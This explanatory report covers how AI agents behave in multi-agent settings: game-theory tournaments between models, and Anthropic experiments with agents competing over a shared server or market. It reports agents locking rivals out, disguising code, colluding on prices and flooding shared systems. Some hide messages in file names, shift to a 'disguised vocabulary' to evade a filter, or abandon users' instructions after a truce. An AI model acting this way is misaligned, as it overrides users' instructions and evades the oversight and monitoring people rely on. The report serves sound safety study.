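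Anthropic measures this kind of awareness in its own safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Mythos 5.2, which the company released together with Fable 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

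As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. They also come from Anthropic's audits, not from Vending-Bench, where a year-long run gives a model far more time to notice something odd. But the increase from one release to the next makes the releases harder to compare. If Opus 5.5 suspects a test more often than Opus 5, some of the apparent improvement in its conduct could come from that suspicion rather than from a change in how it would treat real competitors.

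Real businesses would remove some of this uncertainty. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses on display in early December 2026 had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total. The models have real customers to deceive or treat fairly. But they sell different things, so they compete more for rank than for the same buyers, and they have much less reason to form a cartel than two models running vending machines on the same street.

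## Models from different laboratories in evolutionary tournaments

People can abandon a model that does badly and switch to one that does well, so a model's success affects how many copies of it are in use. Evolutionary tournaments imitate this, unlike the Arena, where a vending agent that finishes last in one game can still play in the next. In these tournaments, several types of player meet in repeated games, and the number of copies of each type in the next generation depends on its score in the current one, so the population can change even if no individual player learns.

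Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were trained differently and competed directly, but their weights stayed fixed and they carried nothing over from one match to the next.

### How the tournaments work

Each match is an iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Piche and colleagues used, in which a lone defector gets 5 points. The match has a fixed probability of ending after each round, which the players know. This probability determines whether cooperating earns more points than defecting. The table gives the expected points against tit-for-tat, ignoring a cap of 30 rounds.

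| Chance of ending after each round | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

Six of the tournaments start with 24 players, two copies each of 12 types. Ten types are classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which always defects after the opponent's first defection. The strongest of these is often a Bayesian player, which estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves and chooses the best reply. The other two types are a Google model and an OpenAI model. Before each move, each model reads the payoffs, the chance that the game will end and the moves so far, then writes its reasoning and choice.

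Every player meets every other, and the number of copies of type i then changes from N_i to

N_i × (F_i / F̄)²

where F_i is the type's average score per move and F̄ is the average of these scores over all types. The researchers round the results to whole numbers and adjust the total back to 24. Each tournament lasts five generations.

### Why a type that wins its matches can decline

The standard model of this kind of selection is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies it to language models with different personas. If x_i is the share of type i in the population,

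rate of change of x_i = x_i · (f_i − f̄)

Here f_i is the average payoff of type i against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, with common types counting for more. Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule instead squares the relative score, which speeds up selection, and gives every type equal weight in the average.

Suppose 60 per cent of a population always defects, the rest plays tit-for-tat, and every match lasts ten rounds. When the two types meet, the defector gets 14 points and tit-for-tat gets 9, or 1.4 and 0.9 a round. Two defectors get 1 each a round, and two tit-for-tat players get 3. In the first generation, the average payoffs are

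defector: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.16

tit-for-tat: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.74

and the population average is 1.39. Treating each generation as one unit of time, the defectors' share changes by 0.6 × (1.16 − 1.39), or about −0.14.

| Generation | Defectors' share | Defectors' payoff | Tit-for-tat's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.16 | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 46% | 1.22 | 2.03 | 1.66 |
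| 3 | 26% | | | |

The defectors never lose a match, but more than half of them are gone after two generations because tit-for-tat players earn so much from each other. This result depends on there being enough tit-for-tat players to meet each other, so defectors would take over if they made up more than about 94 per cent of the population at the start.

The outcome also depends on the length of the matches. If a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, a defector earns about 4 points a round against tit-for-tat, more than the 3 that tit-for-tat earns against itself. Defection then scores higher against both types and spreads from any starting mix.

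### Which models survived

The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how many copies of each remained in the fifth generation and how often each cooperated over the whole tournament.

| Models | Chance of ending | Google copies | OpenAI copies | Google cooperation | OpenAI cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
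| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | 63% | 81% |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | 47% | 80% |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | 2% | 96% |
| Newer, with a random player added each generation | 10% | 3 | 2 | 84% | 87% |

The one dramatic result came from very short matches. Google's model almost always defected and OpenAI's almost always cooperated, and OpenAI's was extinct by the third generation. By the fourth, the only survivors were Google's model and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Nearly every match between them would have given each player 1 point a round, whereas two cooperators would have earned 3 each. Selection had favoured the model that did best against the others, and scores fell across the population.

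The other differences amount to a single copy, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Rounding also hides small differences in performance. A type with two copies normally gains a third only if it scores about 12 per cent above the average, and loses one only if it falls about 13 per cent below. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25 per cent chance of ending, no type gained or lost a copy in any generation. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this setting a "sweet spot" for stability, but it may only mean that nobody's score crossed a threshold. (They also describe the older OpenAI model as declining at 25 per cent, although their population counts show no change.)

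### Responses after a betrayal

The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It began with four copies each of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the Bayesian player and a random player. Each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the round after a lone defection.

| Model | After the opponent defected | After its own defection | Final copies |
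|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 6 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints". Gemini was the least forgiving and tied with the Bayesian player for first place. But Claude forgave more than GPT-4o mini and still finished ahead of it, so forgiveness alone does not explain why GPT-4o mini declined.

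The fingerprints also change with the opponents. Against the classic strategies, at the same 10 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 16 per cent of betrayals, about a third of its rate in this tournament. Gemini still forgave less often than GPT-4o mini in every tournament where both appeared.

### Written reasons and moves

The models explained each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and two language models labelled a tenth of the explanations. Google's models mentioned how long the match might last in about 95 per cent of their labelled explanations, and OpenAI's in 76 per cent. When Google's models mentioned it, they cooperated 87 per cent of the time if the match had a 10 per cent chance of ending, 63 per cent at 25 per cent, and under 1 per cent at 75 per cent, though only the newer Google model played at that last setting. OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more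 when they mentioned it, even though longer and shorter matches call for different play.

The models also retaliated more often after a defection when their explanations considered what the opponent was doing. OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when their explanations did this and never when they did not. Google's models retaliated 97 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning helps to produce their moves. The most persuasive evidence comes from a case where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Gemini once miscalculated the expected length of such a match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, wrote that this was long enough to build trust, and cooperated, which it hardly ever did at that setting. If the match did last 4 rounds, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player would score better than defecting.

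The correlations are weaker evidence, because a general tendency to defect could make a model both write about short matches and defect. Some samples are also tiny. Only ten of the OpenAI explanations from the 75 per cent tournament had agreed labels for whether they mentioned match length. A stronger test would be to change the expected match length partway through a model's written reasoning and check whether its move changed too.

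### Strategies passed between generations

In an earlier experiment, the strategies themselves could improve. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each round, a donor chooses how many units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Everyone can gain if everyone gives, but each donor keeps more by giving nothing. No two agents meet more than once, but the donor sees what the recipient gave its last partner and what that partner had given before, so agents can earn a reputation for generosity.

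After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process repeats for ten generations. The models' weights stay fixed, so all the improvement is in the written strategies.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In one example, Claude's opening donation rose from 40 per cent of its units in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

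The outcome depended on how much the first generation gave as well as on the model. Two of the five Claude groups failed to build up cooperation. Their first generations gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three groups that succeeded. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but a single run per model could have produced a very different ranking.

Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's groups became poorer because they punished recipients in 14 per cent of encounters. Claude's groups became richer but punished recipients in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, so the gain came from the threat of punishment or from chance.

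Every group contained copies of one model, so the experiment shows how each model's strategies develop when it interacts only with copies of itself. It did not test which model would spread in a mixed population. Claude's generous strategies might not survive if many GPT-4o agents joined the group.

### Later tournaments with newer models

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, then turn them into code. Twelve agents, four with each attitude, play each other. The simulation repeatedly copies an agent, favouring high scorers, and removes another at random until only one attitude is left. If scores made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the time.

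With the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude won 14 per cent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent for each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Flipping 10 per cent of moves at random raised the aggressive attitude's share of wins for every model and prompt, probably because an accidental defection can set off a chain of retaliation.

As in the donor game, each population came from a single model. Selection acted on attitudes the researcher had asked for, so the results show how well a model writes each kind of strategy, not how aggressively it would choose to play.

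The models also differed in programming ability, which affects how well a strategy works. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoids this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code for strategies from four Chinese models. The share of runs won by the aggressive attitude ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory sets a model's cooperative disposition, but the study includes only one model from each laboratory, so the differences could come from the particular releases instead. The two Google models in the earlier experiment were 12 percentage points apart, more than any two models in this study.

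### A game with shifting alliances

More players and real negotiation make it harder to say which type of player succeeds. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can talk privately, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but nothing enforces the promises and only one player can win.

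O'Neill and colleagues tested six models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of Google, OpenAI and xAI. From the same 82 starting positions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45 per cent of games, human players 41 per cent, and models assigned at random 22 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partner in 31 per cent of negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the randomly assigned models. But it also kept more of its agreements, 78 per cent compared with 70 per cent, so counting broken promises would miss much of its deception.

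The researchers then gave one player in each game an extra instruction. An ordinary player won 22.2 per cent of games. The player won 12.3 per cent without negotiation, 32.7 per cent when advised to use deception when necessary, and 30.9 per cent when advised to bargain harder or to ask for more troops. The win rate rose with all three pieces of advice, but with 162 games per condition, none of these differences would be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five instructions.

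Deception succeeded here against three opponents who lacked the same advice. The replicator equation also requires the payoff from deception when deceivers are common. In this game the advantage cannot last, because if all four players follow the same advice, each still wins a quarter of the games on average, and they may trust each other less. O'Neill and colleagues did not copy successful players into later games, so it is unknown how far deception would spread.

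### What a laboratory's name can stand for

These contests do not necessarily show that OpenAI trains its models for cooperation and Google for ruthlessness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives some support to the idea that laboratories matter. Among 25 models, cooperation in ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and Affonso calls the provider the dominant predictor. But the same data include both of the newer models from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, along with their successors.

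| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the tournaments | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% |
| Later models | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

The earlier pair is in the same order as in the tournaments, but the later pair is in the reverse order. Whatever made GPT-4o mini cooperative was therefore not a lasting feature of how OpenAI trains models.

Size may matter too. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cooperated 40 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's larger models did so about 70 per cent of the time. However, the larger models played only fixed strategies, while Haiku also played other language models, so part of the gap may come from the opponents. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the three strongest models and the three weakest came from the same three laboratories, so knowing a model's laboratory would not have helped predict its strength. Extra reasoning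 has less consistent effects. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was stronger with reasoning than without, but Affonso found almost no difference in cooperation between versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros gave all their models the same prompt, which rules out differences in wording but not in how models react to it. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies, aggressive wins rose from 2 to 23 per cent, a bigger change than any gap between laboratories with the standard prompt. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models became more cooperative overall as payoffs were scaled up to the usual whole numbers, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the direction of selection in the replicator equation.

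The models in the seventh tournament also differed in age, since Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. They ran with different sampling settings, and their training data are not public. Any of these differences, or several together, could have produced the fingerprints.

Varying the objective directly gives a cleaner comparison. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the replicator equation to agents with three different objectives, and one type came to dominate in a coin-collecting game. The same calculation can be applied to the copies of Qwen that Piche and colleagues trained under three objectives. With equal starting shares and the Trust-and-Split scores, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment would take over. This prediction is fragile because their initial lead is small, but it compares training methods on one base model, whereas a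 contest between laboratories cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

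## Identical models given incompatible tasks

The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) use the same Claude model for every agent in a group. Differences in training therefore cannot explain any fighting between them, although their shared training may affect how they fight and whether they stop. The model's weights stay fixed, so during a run the agents can improve only by reacting to what they see and rewriting their own programs.

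### Three agents and one server

In the main experiment, Anthropic started three copies of one model in Claude Code, its programming tool, each on a separate virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One copy had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

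This situation resembles the game of chicken. Each agent does best if the others give way, but if all three keep installing their own version, the server becomes unusable. Unlike the drivers in chicken, the agents can also lock each other out, or stop and ask which language the server should use.

All the models Anthropic tested soon decided that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised some of their own code. Each agent was right that others kept undoing its work but wrong about why, since its rivals were following instructions as legitimate as its own. Headlines such as TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* made the agents' suspicion sound like a delusion.

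Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Ending | Definition |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | None of these happens |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of 120 episodes (98 per cent). All the models faced the same setting, so the gap must come from differences between the models, which could be in their training or their general ability, since both changed from one release to the next.

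### What a truce can hide

The 98 per cent figure reflects only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. Reporting how many runs involved any agent losing access, and for how long, would give a better idea of the damage.

Truces also differ in what they do for users. In many, the agents removed their harmful code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, which left the decision to people.

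In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead settled the matter themselves by testing how well the application performed in each language. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win. It wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure that favored its own side. After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase and abandoned their instructions.

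*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users got nothing they had asked for. The agreement therefore resembles collusion, because the agents ended their rivalry at the expense of people who had no part in the negotiation. Someone had to be disappointed because the three tasks were incompatible, but nobody asked the users what they cared about, and it may not have been speed.

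### Conflict without opposing tasks

Two other cases suggest that agents can interfere with each other even when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an accident involving Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems. A software fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. One agent's success did not prevent another's, yet many of the agents stopped each other's processes and tried to protect their own with disguises and decoys.

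Some also wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they began to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This was the only such case Anthropic found in its monitoring of internal use, so it appears to be very rare.

In the other case, the agents even had a common goal. When Anthropic had several Claude agents work in parallel on compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

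The migration experiment needs a comparison in which all three agents receive the same target language. If they still fought, the shared server would be a large part of the cause, but if they divided the work or let one agent finish, the incompatible instructions would be the better explanation. Either result would be more informative about the role of goals than a comparison between Claude releases.

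### Copies that agree on prices

The same source reports almost the opposite behaviour in a market. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. In this game, firms sell the same product and each chooses a price. Customers buy from the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the customers.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 90 customers will each buy one unit for up to 16. The table shows what happens in one round.

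| Prices | Seller A's profit | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 16 | 30 × 6 = 180 | 180 |
| A charges 15.99, the others 16 | 90 × 5.99 = 539.10 | 0 |
| All charge 10.01 | 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

Undercutting by a penny almost triples A's profit. The others then have the same reason to undercut A, and the sellers keep lowering their prices until the price is close to cost. Customers benefit, but the sellers make almost no profit.

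Repetition changes the calculation, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other sellers respond to any cut by dropping to cost for good, A earns 539.10 once and almost nothing afterwards. Keeping to 16 earns A 540 over three rounds and more after that. With eight sellers, each earns only 67.50 a round at the high price, so it takes eight rounds to reach 540. More generally, if another round follows with probability δ, n sellers can sustain the high price when

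δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is about 67 per cent for three sellers and 87.5 per cent for eight, so collusion should become harder as the number of sellers grows.

With a private channel, the agents started colluding in the first round, when one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate how they divided the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices exactly through a public listings board.

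The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. In the table, prices match to the penny both when the sellers collude at 16 and when they compete down to 10.01. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not report how far the prices were above cost. It would also help to know whether the agents punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, which would suggest tacit collusion.

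Different models formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, so cartels don't require identical training. Identical training might make them easier to form, because copies are likely to arrive at the same price. Testing this would require comparing groups of copies with mixed groups under the same costs and rules.

The copies cooperated as sellers but fought as programming agents partly because acting alike has different effects in the two games. Sellers can all profit by charging a high price, but programming agents clash when they all install their own versions. The sellers also knew about each other from the first round, whereas each programming agent discovered its rivals when its work started to disappear.

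### When every copy makes the same choice

Anthropic describes the agents as "low variance", meaning that they tend to act alike where people would do many different things. This is clearest in choices where agents gained nothing by matching. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still hit similar problems.

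Similarity between agents changes how a group fails. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a bad decision. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten billion. If they always decide alike, it is 10 per cent. The average number of bad decisions is one in both cases, but agents that always decide alike make either ten bad decisions or none.

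The most dramatic failure occurred in a job-queue experiment, where the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with requests, using programs that sent them 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An agent might do this to get a larger share of the system's capacity. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the capacity. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77 per cent of the capacity. Once all ten switch, each is back to a tenth, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second.

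Agents with different training would have the same incentive, so the flood is weaker evidence than the branch names for the effect of similarity. Similarity may still have made the failure faster or more complete, because no agent held back. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends request limits that agents cannot change, which would work whatever the cause. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motives and willingness to collaborate.

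### Whether copies take their similarity into account

An agent that knows it is playing a copy could use their similarity to cooperate. Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, and suppose the copy makes the same choice with probability r. The expected scores are

cooperate: 3r

defect: r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r

Under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what the copy will do, cooperating scores higher if r is above two thirds. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. The choice does not affect the copy's move, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, which earns one more point whatever the copy does.

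Anthropic's system card reports how models answered written problems on which the two theories recommend different choices. Models that understood the theories better agreed with evidential decision theory more often, and so did models with more time to reason. Mythos 5 often considered a third approach, functional decision theory, which recommends following the general decision-making rule that would lead to the best results. In 102 of its answers, it worked out what this theory or a close relative recommended. In 90 of those, it judged that the recommendation matched evidential decision theory, and it followed the recommendation every time. In the other 12, it judged that the two conflicted, and it followed functional decision theory ten times.

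Anthropic notes that models that favour evidential decision theory may cooperate better with their copies, even without communicating. This cooperation might prevent some conflicts, but would also make it riskier to have such models monitor each other.

Agents do not necessarily act on this reasoning in a game. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their scores. Anthropic does not say which model played or whether the agents knew they faced copies. In the reasoning it quotes from the migration experiment, agents refer to "peers" and "colleagues", so there is little sign that the truces came from an agent recognising its rivals as copies of itself.

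### Why some agents kept fighting

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on how well a model considers other agents' goals and predicts their reactions. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to do this. The mathematics accident also fits this explanation, since agents that mistake a rival for an automatic filter have no reason to negotiate with it.

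But even the older models could predict a rival's behaviour when it helped them fight. Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as the TypeScript version so that another agent's monitoring software would leave it alone, which required a good idea of what the rival was looking for. Opus 4.6 seems to have lacked an understanding of why the rival was there, or a reason to care. The Rust agent's contest shows that an agent can also use its understanding of others to get its own way politely.

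Anthropic's other explanation is that developers want an agent to overcome obstacles without supervision, but also to stop and defer to a person when its instructions are ambiguous. An agent that treats its rivals as one more obstacle will keep escalating, and it can do so without misunderstanding anyone. Mythos Preview, for example, recognised that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless struggle that would make the server unusable.

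The task prompt could matter as much as either explanation. Anthropic has not published the prompts, so it is unclear how strongly it instructed the agents to finish. If it told an agent to get its version running no matter what, the agent was partly just obeying. In a different test of Mythos 5, Anthropic made computer tasks impossible and varied the system prompt to encourage or discourage improper workarounds. The model used them less often when the prompt discouraged them. A one-sentence instruction to stop if somebody else changed the server might likewise have prevented many of the migration agents' fights.

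Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), puts more weight on overeagerness, the tendency to pursue a task by means the user would not want. He argues that as reinforcement learning becomes more aggressive, small mistakes in a setup could cause surprising conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. This explanation fits the mathematics accident well, but it explains the differences between models less easily, because Mythos 5 was slightly more overeager than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on the impossible tasks, yet almost always reached a truce.

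The agents could lock each other out only because they also had administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to normal use, because the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and granted these rights. It therefore warns against using the 98 per cent figure to estimate outcomes in real deployments. Removing the rights would prevent most endings by force, but the agents could still overwrite each other's work as long as they shared the server.

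### Capability and cooperation

Anthropic argues that a model's capability and its consideration for others vary separately. Its main evidence is that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before making peace. It warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

The results support the claim that greater capability does not guarantee better conduct, but not that the two are unrelated. The older and generally weaker Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the worst endings, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model yet on its release, nearly always reached a truce. Capability may help with both fighting and negotiating, so its apparent effect on conduct depends on whether one looks at the first hour or the last.

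Comparing releases cannot isolate the effect of capability, because each release also differs from the last in training. Running one model at several levels of reasoning effort would be a better test, since its weights would stay the same. Faster truces and fewer lockouts at higher effort would suggest that capability helps, while faster lockouts would strengthen the support for Anthropic's warning.

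### Training copies to work together

Copies can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents, during tests of their cybersecurity skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents hid messages to each other in file names on a shared system and passed on ways to break in. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

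OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role, because it made them more willing to defer to others. If so, developers cannot prevent turf wars just by training agents to go along with their peers. Anderson expects training agents to resist exploitation to have drawbacks too, since it may tie them more closely to their own goals and make conflict more likely.

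He also warns that when one copy misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. The OpenAI case is only partial evidence that misbehavior spreads among copies. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because a copy may share the weakness it is supposed to detect.

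## What tests of one model miss

A test of one agent would not have revealed the fights over the shared server, because a Claude agent working alone on a migration has no other agent to lock out. Developers still test models mostly one at a time. As of August 2026, Anderson had found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards: Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

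The argument that testing one model is not enough has three premises. An agent's behavior depends on its partners, those partners change, and a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. The third premise is the hardest to establish. Most of the evidence for it comes from teams whose agents all run on the same model with fixed weights, so it concerns groups in general more than rivals with different training.

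### Partners affect conduct, and partners change

The evolutionary tournaments already support the first premise, since GPT-4o mini was far more forgiving in one tournament than in another. Driving conventions give a simpler case. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so a test of each model on its own country's rule would find nothing wrong. (A pair trained on the same rule would have been a better control, because the extra training may have made the models worse drivers in general.)

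Not every model changes its behavior depending on its partner. The agents that Piche and colleagues rewarded for their own points seem to have asked for every coin whoever they faced. A test with one partner would have been enough to predict their behavior, though not their earnings.

If a model's conduct depends on its rivals, even a good multi-agent test goes out of date quickly. Rivals change whenever a developer releases a new model, and faster if they learn or take notes during a contest. None of the models in the Arena's July round played in the September round.

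### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Should they cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Claude agents overwrite each other's fixes for the same bug |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | Agents lock each other out of a server |
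| Collusion | Usually partly opposed | No | Vending agents agree on a minimum price |

Miscoordination can depend on how choices are spread within a group, even if the average choice stays the same. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents finished all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose B. Giving the members of a group different random numbers hardly changed how often one model chose A (158 of 216 choices, compared with 160), but it mixed the choices within groups enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job. No group could have succeeded if its members had all chosen the same option, whatever the average across groups.

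Conflict here covers any outcome in a mixed-motive game that the players could have replaced with one that was better for some of them and worse for none. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and overuse of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues cite tests with fisheries, pastures and pollution, in which even the most advanced language models avoided a collapse only 54 per cent of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, where price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers.

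No single score for cooperativeness could predict all three failures. An agent that readily goes along with others may be less likely to fight over a server but more likely to join a cartel.

### One agent against an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to write consulting proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One proposal was on how a regional bank could increase its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents had to write software. One was a news recommender, which could gain views by promoting misinformation. The other was a system for deciding which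 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating fewer patients saves money.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. A language model scored the ethics of the proposals using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on the share of misinformation in the recommendations or the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

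| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams had higher business scores than single agents in all three settings, by as much as 0.550 in consulting. Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks, and a refusal gets a high ethics score, but this explains only 22 per cent of their lead in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also rated the single agents' ethics higher, at 0.72 to 0.38. The language model scored them 0.85 and 0.42, so its scores may somewhat overstate the difference.

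Transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. And when an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one run of the recommender task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

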